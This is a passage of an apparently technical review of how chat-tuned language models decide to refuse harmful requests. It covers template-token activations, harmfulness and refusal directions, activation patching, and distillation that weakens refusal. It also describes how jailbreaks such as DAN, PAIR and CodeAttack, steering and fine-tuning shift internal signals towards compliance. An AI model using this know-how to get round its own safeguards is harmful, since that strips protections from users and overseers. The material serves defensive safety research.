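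The hybrid scored 0.239 over the full reply and 0.507 over the first nine tokens they counted. These numbers mean little without the baselines.

| What produces the next token | KL, full reply | KL, first nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| Chat model's upper layers, base activations at every token | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| The same, with chat activations at template tokens | 0.239 | 0.507 |

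The middle row is the right baseline because the chat model's upper layers already produce some chat behaviour by themselves. Relative to that row, restoring the template tokens closes 52% of the gap early in the reply but only 15% over the whole reply. Adding every latent in the crosscoder closes 78% and 59%, respectively. Template positions therefore hold much of what shapes the opening of a reply, which is the part that matters most for refusal, but fairly little of what shapes the rest.

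The nine tokens are the second through tenth of the response. Minder and colleagues left out the first because the model predicts it from a template token, where the hybrid has the chat model's own activation and the divergence would be close to zero. Leaving it out makes the comparison with other interventions fair, but it also excludes the token at which many refusals begin. The test also used 512 ordinary chats, so it concerns chat behaviour in general.

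The swap also doesn't show that the decision forms in the template region. By layer 13, the chat model's lower layers have already moved information from the request to the tokens after it. If those layers had recognised a harmful request at its own tokens and copied the result forward, the hybrid would score just as well. Two more runs would make the numbers easier to interpret. One would restore chat activations at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, to test whether the effect is specific to template tokens. The other would reverse the swap, using base activations at template tokens only, to test whether the chat model needs its own activations there.

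### Harmless training with and without the template

Budathoki and colleagues tested the second prediction in September 2026. They used knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. Half of the training objective rewarded the student for reproducing reference answers, and the other half for matching the teacher's next-token probabilities. The students were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, chat models that already refused harmful requests. They were trained on about 11,400 harmless instructions with answers.

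The team trained each student this way once with its own chat template and once in a plain format, with an introductory sentence and ordinary headings for the instruction and the response. They then tested every student with the chat template. In an earlier, related study from 2024, Lyu and colleagues found that models stay safer if developers fine-tune them in a task-style format and test them in a safety-oriented one.

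On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, Gemma complied with 16.0% before distillation. After distillation, it complied with 19.2% when trained in the plain format and 51.4% when trained with the template. Both versions were trained on the same data, which contained nothing harmful. The table gives the changes for all three students, together with a second test in the plain format. Each change is measured against the undistilled student in the same test format.

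| Change in harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench, in points | Trained plain, tested with template | Trained with template, tested with template | Trained plain, tested plain | Trained with template, tested plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.6 | +4.1 | +15.5 | +19.2 |
| Gemma | +3.1 | +35.3 | +21.1 | +51.6 |
| Qwen | −1.4 | +4.7 | +12.7 | +9.2 |

The first two columns fit the prediction, though Gemma accounts for most of the effect. The last two columns complicate it. Students trained in the plain format refused less often in that format, but their refusal rate under the template barely changed. Students trained with the template refused less often in both formats, and for Llama and Gemma the drop was larger in the plain format. Template training therefore weakens something the model also relies on when the template is absent, which would not happen if the mechanism were confined to the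 template's own tokens.

Results from the undistilled students support the same reading. Replacing the template with plain headings raised Gemma's harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench only from 16.0% to 19.9%, and the other two students' by less than nine percentage points. Most refusals remained, even though plain headings contain none of the special markers. The headings do still signal that a reply is due and provide positions after the request where information could gather.

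#### How even the pattern is

Results on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, are less consistent. When the models were tested with the template, template training raised harmful compliance by 27.6 points for Llama, 8.0 for Gemma and 13.1 for Qwen. Plain training raised it by only 2.7 points for Gemma and 0.1 for Qwen, but by 17.6 for Llama. When tested in the plain format, Gemma lost more refusals from plain training than from template training.

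Llama's 17.6 looks like an oddity of one run. When Budathoki and colleagues changed the formula for matching the teacher, Llama scored about 12.5% on HarmBench after plain training, close to its 12.2% before distillation, but still above 26% after template training. Fine-tuning Llama without a teacher gave 12.2% without the template and 22.5% with it. Gemma showed the reverse under this fine-tuning, with 20.4% without the template and 13.3% with it. The larger Gemma and Llama models, which served as teachers, also lost more refusals under template fine-tuning, so the effect isn't limited to small students.

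Training in the test format may simply change a model more. Template-trained students also improved more at ordinary instructions, so the loss of refusals might be a by-product of stronger learning. Budathoki and colleagues reply that Llama was worse at following instructions after plain distillation than after template fine-tuning, yet complied with more HarmBench requests, but this comparison depends on the run that looks odd.

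The mixing experiment is a better answer. Gemma scored 29.6 on ordinary instructions with the template on half of the training examples, and 30.2 with it on all of them. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 38.9% to 51.4% between the same two conditions. Extending the template to the other half barely improved the task score but weakened refusal further, so learning the task and losing refusal are at least partly separate.

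#### Crossing the teacher's and the student's templates

The teacher and student normally use the same format. Budathoki and colleagues also gave them different formats, for Gemma and Llama, to find out whether the teacher's or the student's format causes the damage. These are Gemma's results on SORRY-Bench.

| Change in Gemma's harmful compliance, in points | Teacher in plain format | Teacher with template |
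|---|---|---|
| Student in plain format | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Student with template | +2.3 | +35.3 |

Neither the teacher's template nor the student's does much alone, and the damage comes when both are present. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the student's template is the main driver. Yet fine-tuning Gemma with the template and no teacher raised its harmful compliance by 37.1 points, so a teacher with a template can't be a requirement. It seems more likely that a teacher in the plain format limits how much the student changes, perhaps because its probabilities conflict with what the student would otherwise learn under the template. Measuring how far each student's outputs moved on harmless requests would test this.

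#### Changes in the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each student before and after distillation, always with the chat template in place. After plain training, the cosine similarity between the two directions, which equals 1 when they are identical, was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three students. After template training, it fell to 0.75 for Llama, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.53 for Gemma. The distance between the harmful and harmless averages along the direction also shrank, from 369 to 176 for Gemma.

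The choice of prompts weakens this seemingly direct evidence that template training reshapes the representation behind refusal. The harmless prompts came from the same collection as the distillation data. A template-trained student had therefore been trained on such prompts in the same format used for the measurement, and a shift in the harmless average alone could rotate the direction. Using harmless prompts from an unrelated source would remove this doubt. The size of the rotation also predicts behaviour poorly. Qwen's direction rotated about as far as Gemma's, but its harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by only 4.7 points, compared with 35.3 for Gemma.

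A small test on 40 harmful requests suggests that the rotated direction still contributes to refusal. Removing it from the template-trained students raised harmful compliance from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Llama's compliance fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of its 40 outputs had become repetitive or off-topic, and the judge counted those as safe.

#### Removing one component at a time

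No single template component explains the loss of refusals across the three model families. If only one special marker were associated with refusal, removing it at test time should eliminate the difference in compliance between template-trained students and the originals. Budathoki and colleagues tested this on HarmBench. When they removed the markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn, the template-trained students still complied more than the originals, by 9.4 points for Llama, 7.7 for Gemma and 6.0 for Qwen. When they removed the role markers, the students complied more by 2.4 points for Llama and 8.2 for Gemma, but less by 3.0 points for Qwen.

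The reversal for Qwen comes more from the original model than from distillation. Removing only the role markers raised the undistilled Qwen's harmful compliance from 17.7% to 48.8%, while removing the whole template raised it only to 32.1%. For the undistilled Gemma, removing the whole template made little difference, with harmful compliance at 14.5% compared with 11.6% under the full template. Refusal evidently depends on the template more in some model families than in others, so a result from one family is weak evidence for a general claim.

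### How a fixed phrase becomes tied to refusal

The distillation experiments weaken refusals learned in earlier training. Observing an association form requires starting from a base model, as *Refuse without Refusal* did in its September 2026 experiment with the opening "Thank you for asking!". It trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests. In the comparison condition, the responses to harmful requests only explained the danger, without a set refusal phrase. The other conditions put an opening before the same explanations.

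| Opening of the safety responses | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmless OKTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 60% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44% | 46% |
| A standard refusal sentence | 39% | 41% |
| Fifteen different refusal sentences | 55% | 55% |

OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. The polite phrase caused most of the damage that an explicit refusal caused, and varying the refusal sentence undid part of it. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below in every version, so these models became worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones without becoming noticeably safer. The results support the idea that training attaches behaviour more easily to a string that never changes than to one that varies.

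Training can also attach an opening to a single word in the request. In another version, only the responses to requests containing "shoot" had the refusal sentence, about 51 of the 256. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%. It answered other questions about as often as the models whose refusal sentence was attached to a different word.

The parallel with chat templates is limited. "Thank you for asking!" appeared in the safety responses and not in the general ones, so it perfectly predicted a warning in the training set. A chat template precedes warnings and recipes alike, so it doesn't predict which will follow. The model also had to produce the phrase, which is already part of choosing a reply. The experiment makes it credible that training ties refusal to a meaningless fixed string, but for a template, the tie would have to involve the string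 together with something about the request.

### Assistant behaviour without chat training

One finding seems to imply that the template contributes little. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* kept all of Qwen3-4B-Base's weights frozen and trained only steering vectors to make it act as an assistant, using as few as 100 sample conversations. There was one vector for each of the 36 layers, or three per layer in the better runs. With the vectors added, the base model followed instructions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and came close to the official chat version on a simple test of 25 tasks. Its main weakness was in ending its turns properly.

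If a fixed set of added vectors can do this, the base model must already contain most of what an assistant needs, and chat training may mainly select it. That would make it less likely that chat training builds a whole refusal mechanism at the template tokens.

But the experiment probably did use some kind of template. The post doesn't specify its prompt format, though several details suggest that the turns were labelled. The author trained the vectors on the user's turns as well as the assistant's, and the test software checked whether the model wrote a new "user:" label. The vectors were closest to the embeddings of the words "user" and "assistant", so they may have worked by strengthening the model's response to those labels, much as a change of opening redirected the base model Olmo. The grading covered helpfulness, coherence, following instructions and ending turns, but not refusal.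 The same vectors would have to be tested on harmful and harmless requests, with and without the labels, before the result could be evidence against the template playing a role in refusal.

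## Reading harmfulness and refusal at different token positions

Comparing models before and after training shows that chat behaviour concentrates around the template, but doesn't show what the activations there represent. They could carry information about the harm in a request, the coming refusal, or both. Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together in ordinary test sets, so Zhao and colleagues separated them by looking at the model's mistakes.

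### Sorting requests by the model's mistakes

The experiments used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and requests with no adversarial phrasing. The requests fall into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered, and harmless ones that it refused.

The refused harmful and answered harmless requests serve as reference groups. Averaging each group's activations at one position and layer gives two centroids, $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$. Each request from the two mistake groups then gets a score for how much closer its activation $h$ lies to one centroid than to the other. With squared distances, the score is

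$$\|h-\mu_B\|^2-\|h-\mu_H\|^2 = 2\,(\mu_H-\mu_B)\cdot\left(h-\frac{\mu_H+\mu_B}{2}\right)$$

A positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones. The right-hand side shows that only the component of $h$ along $\mu_H-\mu_B$ affects the score, so sorting requests into clusters this way amounts to projecting their activations onto a difference-of-means direction.

| Mistake group | Expected if harmfulness sorts the activations | Expected if the coming reply sorts them | Found at the instruction-end position | Found at the prompt-end position |
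|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Near refused harmful | Near answered harmless | Near refused harmful | Near answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Near answered harmless | Near refused harmful | Near answered harmless | Near refused harmful |

The grouping reverses within the few tokens of the template region. In the late layers, the prompt-end result was almost certain in advance, because the model computes the first token of its reply from the activation at that position, so requests that get the same opening must have similar activations there. The instruction-end result is more informative because the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

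Zhao and colleagues note, against their own interpretation, that activations at the end of the prompt could still group by harmfulness if the model had misclassified the requests in both mistake groups and this had caused the mistakes. The model's classification would then have to change between the end of the request and the end of the template, which clustering can't rule out.

#### Neighbouring positions and longer conversations

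The team repeated the analysis at every template token after the request and at the last three tokens of the request itself, averaging over the middle layers. The instruction-end position was the only one at which, in every model, both mistake groups fell where their harmfulness would predict.

Surprisingly, the request tokens just before it failed, even though they often follow everything in the request except a full stop or question mark. The model may gather the meaning of a sentence at its end. The identity of the final token may also account for some of the separation between harmful and harmless requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that which token ended the instruction explained almost all the variation along the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

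*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the activations for harmless requests its model refused overlapped with those for requests it answered, whereas grouping by behaviour would have put them with the refusals. The overlap may come from measuring a layer too early for the coming reply to dominate the activations. If so, activations group by behaviour only from some later layer on.

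In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) extended the two readings to conversations of up to ten turns with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They computed harmfulness directions from 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones matched by topic, and the outcome direction by subtracting failed attacks from successful ones. Every goal in the second comparison is harmful, so the outcome direction reflects harmfulness less than it would with the usual subtraction.

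The two kinds of direction were only weakly aligned. Harmfulness became easier to read as the attacks went on, while the outcome stayed harder to read. This supports there being two separate signals, though the analysis is correlational. The outcome may also have been harder to read because Husieva and Alvarez read it at the end-of-turn marker (position 12 in the France example) rather than at the prompt-end position (16). If the decision forms across the template region, it might be incomplete at the region's first token.

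### The reply-inversion test

The vector $\mu_H-\mu_B$ is the harmfulness direction when computed at the instruction-end position and the refusal direction when computed at the prompt-end position. Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. They also found that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, as one would expect if many kinds of harm led to one kind of response.

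Low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is by itself weak evidence that they encode different information, because a model could store the same information along different directions at different positions. Steering with either direction makes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request or just triggers a refusal.

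In the reply-inversion test, those two effects lead to different answers. The prompt contains the user's request, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A judgement of harm therefore calls for "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse favours "No". The experimenter steers the model and reads its answer. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with two requests.

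| What the user wants | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The cake example is good evidence about the harmfulness direction because the same vector that produces refusals in an ordinary prompt produces "Certainly" here. A fixed preference for negative words can't explain both results.

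For the refusal direction, the cake example shows much less, because the answer was already "No" and a vector with no effect would have given the same result. The bomb example is more useful because adding the refusal direction changes "Certainly" to "No", whereas a stronger judgement of harm would have kept the answer at "Certainly". This result is also the best reply to the counterargument about misjudged requests. If the prompt-end activations had been grouped by perceived harm, the direction computed from them should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly".

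#### What a "No" measures

A reader of the work objected that "No" isn't a refusal in this test, because it answers the question rather than declining to answer it. If so, a refusal direction that produces "No" hasn't produced a refusal, which casts doubt on the claim that the direction controls refusing.

The team replied that "refusal rate" in this test means the share of "No" answers, because the prompt asks for one of two words. They said the direction is named for its function, because steering along it makes the model produce words that mean refusal, and the context determines which words. They accepted that this may be shallower than a true refusal. If the prompt didn't ask for one of two words, they expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

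If the refusal direction mainly makes negative openings more likely, reading it at the prompt-end position is close to reading the model's next word, and the decision to refuse may have formed at an earlier layer or position.

Changing the answer words would help measure how much of the effect depends on wording. The prompt could ask for "A" if the request could cause harm and "B" if it couldn't, with the letters swapped in half the trials. Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request should still change the answer to the letter that stands for harm. The refusal direction should not change the answer if its effect depends on negative words, although the model might decline to choose either letter.

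Refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B seem to carry more than a preference for "No". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found that they mainly tracked the reason given for refusing. The paper rewrote the prompts behind a direction so that they kept their topic but invited a different kind of refusal. When asked about human taxidermy, the unsteered model replied that it could not provide the procedures. After steering with the direction from the rewritten prompts, it replied that as an AI it couldn't perform actions in the real world. The reason for refusing is still part of the coming reply, so this result fits Zhao and colleagues' account of the prompt-end position.

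### A detector that reads the end of the request

If the harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction stays accurate even when the model answers a request it should refuse, a detector can use that reading to flag harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, the *latent guard*, which classifies requests by how their activations cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content.

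The latent guard's largest reported advantage over Llama Guard was on harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse because of their persuasive wording. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. On the other tests, which included adversarial suffixes and prompt templates, it was competitive with Llama Guard and sometimes better.

All the persuasion prompts are harmful, so the 75% is a detection rate, and a guard that flagged every request would score 100%. The latent guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so it wasn't flagging everything. Anyone deploying it would still need to know its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, where harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

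A fine-tuning experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than the detection rates are. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness reading hardly changed, so the reading isn't sufficient for refusal. The fine-tuning must have altered either a later step or a signal that this reading misses.

Some adversarial prompts have a similar effect without any retraining. They moved the prompt-end score to the side of the answered requests, but for some of these prompts the instruction-end score stayed clearly on the harmful side.

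### Training both readings on the same requests

If some harmful requests get through because a harmfulness signal at one token position fails to produce a refusal signal at another, training the two signals to rise together should help. Chua, Wu and colleagues tried this in July 2026 in *HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling.

#### How attacks look before the training

Chua and colleagues extracted both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. On Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also propose that recognising harm and acting on it have separate axes, whose relation changes with depth. A single similarity value, such as the 0.1 for Llama 2, therefore may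 not hold throughout a model.

Chua and colleagues then used both directions to measure harmfulness and refusal at layer 27 of Llama during successful attacks. DAN, which gives the model a persona, left the harmfulness reading high and the refusal reading low, as the two-position account predicts. CodeAttack, which hides a request in program code, left both readings low.

PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, is harder to explain. It made the harmfulness reading negative, but the model complied even though the refusal direction stayed active, so activity along that direction at the prompt-end position can't be the whole decision to refuse. The negative harmfulness reading may also reflect how the rewritten requests end more than what they mean, because it was especially strong in layers 0 to 4, where few layers have added to the final token's embedding.

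The team also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. Replies to PAIR prompts resembled other harmful replies along both the harmfulness and refusal directions computed at those tokens, even though the requests had not registered as harmful. This fits the earlier finding that inserting an assistant header partway through a harmful reply can restore refusal.

#### The training objective and its results

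Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the instruction-end activation and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the activation at a template token after the request and the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, HARC minimises

$$L_h=\max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{ref}})$$

For harmless prompts it minimises $\max(0,p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,p_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises a positive value of either reading. A matching loss applies to the first 32 reply tokens. Two other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour on harmless ones.

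No term in the formula makes one similarity depend on the other, despite the word "coupling". Each similarity has its own target, and they rise together because the same prompts raise both.

| Model and training | PAIR success | CodeAttack success | Mean success, four attacks | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 47.0% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, plain refusal training | 4.7% | 45.5% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
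| Llama, HARC | 6.0% | 29.0% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, original | 74.8% | 41.7% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, plain refusal training | 15.7% | 50.5% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0% | 34.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC moved the activations for PAIR prompts into the region of ordinary harmful requests, and PAIR's success rate fell sharply. CodeAttack's activations stayed with those of harmless requests, and its success rate fell by only 6 to 8 points. This pattern does not confirm that the two directions control refusal, because plain refusal training on the same data, with no loss term on the directions, stopped PAIR about as well and also failed against CodeAttack.

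HARC's clearest advantage is on harmless questions. It refused fewer of them than the original models did, while plain training more than doubled the refusals. Even here the cause is uncertain, because plain training also lacked the penalty for drifting on harmless prompts, which could account for part of the difference.

Chua and colleagues found that training on prompt positions alone reduced harmful compliance about as much as the full method, as did training on reply positions alone. These experiments pose a further problem for the two-position account, because varying the weights can't separate $p_{\text{harm}}$ from $p_{\text{ref}}$, which share one weight in the objective. A better test would train only $p_{\text{harm}}$, without any refusal text. If the model passes information about harm from the request to the template region and refuses on that basis, $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the refusal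 rate should also rise.

The account may also fit some models better than others. Chua and colleagues tested five model families and found the clearest separation between the two prompt directions in Llama and Gemma, and more overlap in Mistral and Qwen.

### Consequences for the three hypotheses

These readings best fit the view that refusal is decided at the template tokens. When the model answers a harmful request, its activations still resemble those for refused requests at the request's last token, but resemble those for answered requests by the end of the template. The difference that predicts the reply therefore becomes dominant somewhere between those positions. The fine-tuning result also supports this view, since refusals disappeared while activations at the end of the request changed little.

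This weakens the hypothesis that the refusal decision is present across token positions, without ruling it out. The clustering score measures activations along only one direction, so it could miss a smaller signal about the coming reply in another direction at the instruction-end position. An experimenter could look for this signal by training a probe at that position, using only harmful requests, to distinguish those the model refuses from those it answers.

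Zhao and colleagues kept the chat template in place throughout, so their clustering results can't show whether the template's tokens must be present for a harmfulness signal to take effect.

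## Patching the request and the template region separately

Clustering shows which requests a model's activations resemble at each position, but the model may not use that resemblance. Patching can test whether it does. Leong and colleagues patched the request and the template region separately in an experiment published in July 2025 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Their experiment is the main evidence that refusal relies on the template.

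The researchers tested six safety-trained chat models: Gemma 2 in two sizes, Llama 2 7B, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and the harmless ones from a cleaned version of the Alpaca instruction collection. The requests in a pair had to have the same number of tokens. Because tokenizers split text differently, the researchers built separate pairs for each model.

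### Which region the last token attends to

The experiment starts with attention at the prompt-end position $T$. Each head there spreads a total weight of one over all the positions it can read. Leong and colleagues add up the weight $A_{T,i}$ that falls on a region $R$ and average it over $N$ requests:

$$\alpha_R(l,h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i\in R}A^{(l,h,j)}_{T,i},\qquad \delta_R(l,h)=\alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}(l,h)-\alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}(l,h)$$

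A positive $\delta_R$ means that head $h$ in layer $l$ attends more to the region when the request is harmful. Large positive shifts outnumbered large negative ones for the template region, while large negative shifts were more common for the request. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attends from the final newlines to the noun "tea" when the request is harmless, but to the role name "assistant" when it is harmful.

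Because the attention weights add up to one, any attention that leaves the request must go to other tokens, and these aren't always in the template. In Llama 2, attention to the request fell by 0.178 on average, while attention to the template rose by only 0.025. Nearly all the rest went to the first token of the prompt, which comes too early to contain anything about the request. Heads often put their weight on that token when no other token is relevant, a pattern known as an attention sink. Llama 3 8B fits the claim better, since 0.045 of the 0.050 lost from the request went to the template region.

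Even a clean shift would say little about cause. What a head writes to the last token depends on the weights and also on the *value states* $v_i$, the vectors it reads at each position:

$$\text{output}_T=\Big(\sum_{i\le T}A_{T,i}\,v_i\Big)W_O,\qquad v_i=x_iW_V$$

An attention head's large weight on a value state that is the same for every request contributes nothing to the difference between refusing and complying. Later layers may also not use what the head writes. To learn whether the content of a region matters, the experimenter has to change that content.

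### Swapping what the last token reads

The patching experiment uses a single number to measure how close the model is to complying. Leong and colleagues take the mean last-layer activation at the prompt-end position for harmless requests, subtract the mean for harmful ones, and project each new activation onto the difference. This projection, which they call the compliance metric, separated harmless from harmful requests in cross-validation with 98.7% accuracy on average across models. The metric is based on types of request rather than types of reply, but the two should nearly coincide here because the model predicts the first word of its reply directly from the last layer at this position.

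The experimenter first runs a harmless request and stores every head's value states at every position. The model then processes the harmful request as usual up to the last template token. At that token, chosen heads receive the stored harmless value states for one region, either the request or the template, and the original harmful ones for the other. The compliance score measures how far the swap moved the model.

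Some heads matter much more than others, so the team first ranked them by swapping both regions at once, one head at a time. It then went down the ranking for each region separately, adding heads to the patch and measuring the cumulative effect. The prompt-end position stays out of every patch because the score comes from there. To compare models, Leong and colleagues normalise the effect:

$$\text{normalised effect}=\frac{m(\text{harmful, patched})-m(\text{harmful})}{m(\text{harmless})-m(\text{harmful})}$$

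Zero means that the patch changed nothing, and one means that the harmful request now scores like a harmless one. (The paper prints the two terms of the denominator in the opposite order, which would make every successful patch negative.)

Swapping value states in the template region had a large effect even with a small number of heads. Swapping them in the request did little, and in most models a wide gap between the two effects remained however many heads the patch included. The shared ranking of heads can't explain a gap that persists when nearly all heads are patched, though it could have favoured the template at the start of the curves, since the top heads may be the ones that read from it. When the team kept a version of the template patch active while the models wrote their replies, the models complied with many requests they would otherwise have refused, and a few replies opened with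 content that seemed to come from the harmless request.

### The route and the origin of the information

These results count against a pure format gate, because patching the activations at the template tokens moved the score towards compliance even though the tokens themselves stayed the same. They also count against the strictest position-general hypothesis, which predicts that the activations at the request's own positions would have kept the model refusing.

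Leong and colleagues go further than patching the request can support when they conclude that the core computation of safety happens in heads that process the template region, with information from the request playing a limited part. In the sixteen-token France prompt, patching the request changes what position 16 reads from positions 6 to 11. But positions 12 to 15 have already attended to the harmful request, and their states still contain whatever they collected. Position 16 reads those unchanged states, and the model refuses. The patch therefore shows that the last token doesn't need to read the request directly, but not that the template region would signal harm if the request had been harmless from the start.

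Any difference between two prompts at the template positions comes from the request. The experiment shows that this information reaches the last token mostly through the other template tokens.

Two features of the design limit even that finding. The paired requests match in length but not in topic, so a swap changes the subject and the kind of task as well as the harmfulness. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching traces every difference between the two prompts, including unintended ones. The small effect in the request region may also understate the direct route's influence. Models can have backup components that take over when an intervention disables the usual ones, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. The opposite swap would help test the direct route. If harmful value states from the request alone can push a harmless prompt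 towards refusal, the direct route works even though the model doesn't normally need it.

### The recomputation control

To learn how long the request itself still matters, the experimenter has to change its states early enough for the template states to respond. At some layer $l$, replace the residual stream at every request position with the one from the harmless run:

$$x_i^{(l)}\leftarrow x_i^{(l)}(\text{harmless})\qquad\text{for every request position } i$$

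The model then computes all later layers at all positions, so the template tokens attend to the altered request. A second run makes the same replacement but holds template positions 12 to 15 at their values from the harmful request. The difference between the two runs is the part of the effect that passes through those positions. In the invented numbers below, the harmless request scores 10.

| Invented run | Compliance score | Share of the gap closed |
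|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no patch | −10 | 0% |
| Request replaced at layer 2, template states held | −9 | 5% |
| Request replaced at layer 2, template states recomputed | 9 | 95% |
| Request replaced at layer 20, template states recomputed | −9 | 5% |

The third row shows that the request determines nearly all of the result, with 90 of the 95 points passing through the template. The second row alone could suggest that the request hardly matters, because the template states were held fixed. By layer 20, the information has already moved on from the request, and changing the request has no more effect than it did with the template states held.

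Patching the request positions at the embedding layer is equivalent to typing the harmless request, so it closes the whole gap in refusal. The depth at which the effect fades is more informative. If it fades before the request positions contain a usable representation of harmfulness, the model must have moved information about the words to the template positions and computed harmfulness there. If it fades later, the model may have computed harmfulness at the request positions and then moved the result to the template positions. Pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in harmfulness would make the two cases easier to tell apart.

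Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, applied this kind of patch to harmless tasks, such as returning the value listed under "fruit" or "metal". They swapped the states of the one word that differed between two prompts and resumed the run. In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the swap often flipped the answer in early layers but almost never beyond a certain depth, which they call the onset. In the 8B model, swapping the state of the final token had almost no effect before the onset and a moderate effect after it. Control swaps at tokens that were identical in both prompts flipped no answers.

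So a patch at the instruction can fail because it is applied at too late a layer. The onset is not necessarily a sharp boundary, because the method fits a single step to each curve and reports one layer even when the decline is gradual.

### The hand-over in refusal

Several experiments have applied patches with recomputation to refusal. The earliest, *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, a post from December 2023, used 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object the user wanted to make. It copied residual states from the harmful runs into the harmless ones. To induce refusal, the copy had to be at the object word in early layers and at the last token in late layers. This is unsurprising, since patching the object word swaps the object and patching the last token swaps the output. In layers 5 to 15, however, copying the state at a single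 token in between, the opening bracket of the template's closing tag, also induced refusal.

Copying the bracket's state at layer 9 made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, but the model still called it a pie. The bracket therefore carried a refusal signal separate from the object that caused it. Attention heads in layers 5 to 10 had brought most of that signal to the bracket. By this depth, Llama 2 had evidently turned "bomb" into something more general, though the experiment doesn't show whether this happened at the object word or at the bracket.

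In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan reports a similar sequence for a few pairs of prompts that differ by one word. Up to about layer 6, patching the subject word alone restored the full refusal score. After layer 12, only patching the last token had any effect. Between those layers, the influence moved gradually from the subject word to the last token.

Tan also found a direct route from the subject word to the last token. In eight middle-layer heads, the last token attended strongly to the subject word, and replacing those heads' outputs with harmless ones closed about 90% of the gap. This seems to contradict Leong and colleagues, who found that the last token gains little from attending to the request. The prompt format may explain part of the discrepancy. Only two tokens follow the subject word in Tan's prompt, whereas the full Gemma template has five. With fewer tokens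 in between to carry the information, it may have had to pass directly to the last token. Intervening on the same heads also failed to reduce refusals on more varied prompts, so Tan suspects that the heads are specific to this format.

#### Punctuation after the harmful word

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case, in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, that refusal is decided at the request's own tokens. They copied states from harmful into harmless prompts on Qwen2.5 3B, three layers at a time at a single token, and counted how often the model then refused. Across 40 prompt pairs, patching the harmful word caused refusals from the shallow layers on. The effect peaked in the intermediate layers at the tokens immediately after that word. In a question about making a bomb, for example, the next token is the question mark, which ends the instruction. The effect then weakened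 and partly recovered at the last template token.

Hu and colleagues infer that safety methods which read only the last position miss the strongest signal. But their comparison puts that position at a disadvantage. Qwen's refusals begin with "I'm sorry", and its helpful replies can begin with "I'm happy". A late-layer patch at the last template token can produce "I'm", but the model predicts the next word at a new position, where most of what it reads is unpatched. Hu and colleagues saw some patches produce "I'm" and then "happy". A patch at the question mark stays available to every later token, including those in the reply. The experiment is good evidence that states within the request can cause a refusal, as the position-general hypothesis requires, but weaker evidence that they matter more than the template.

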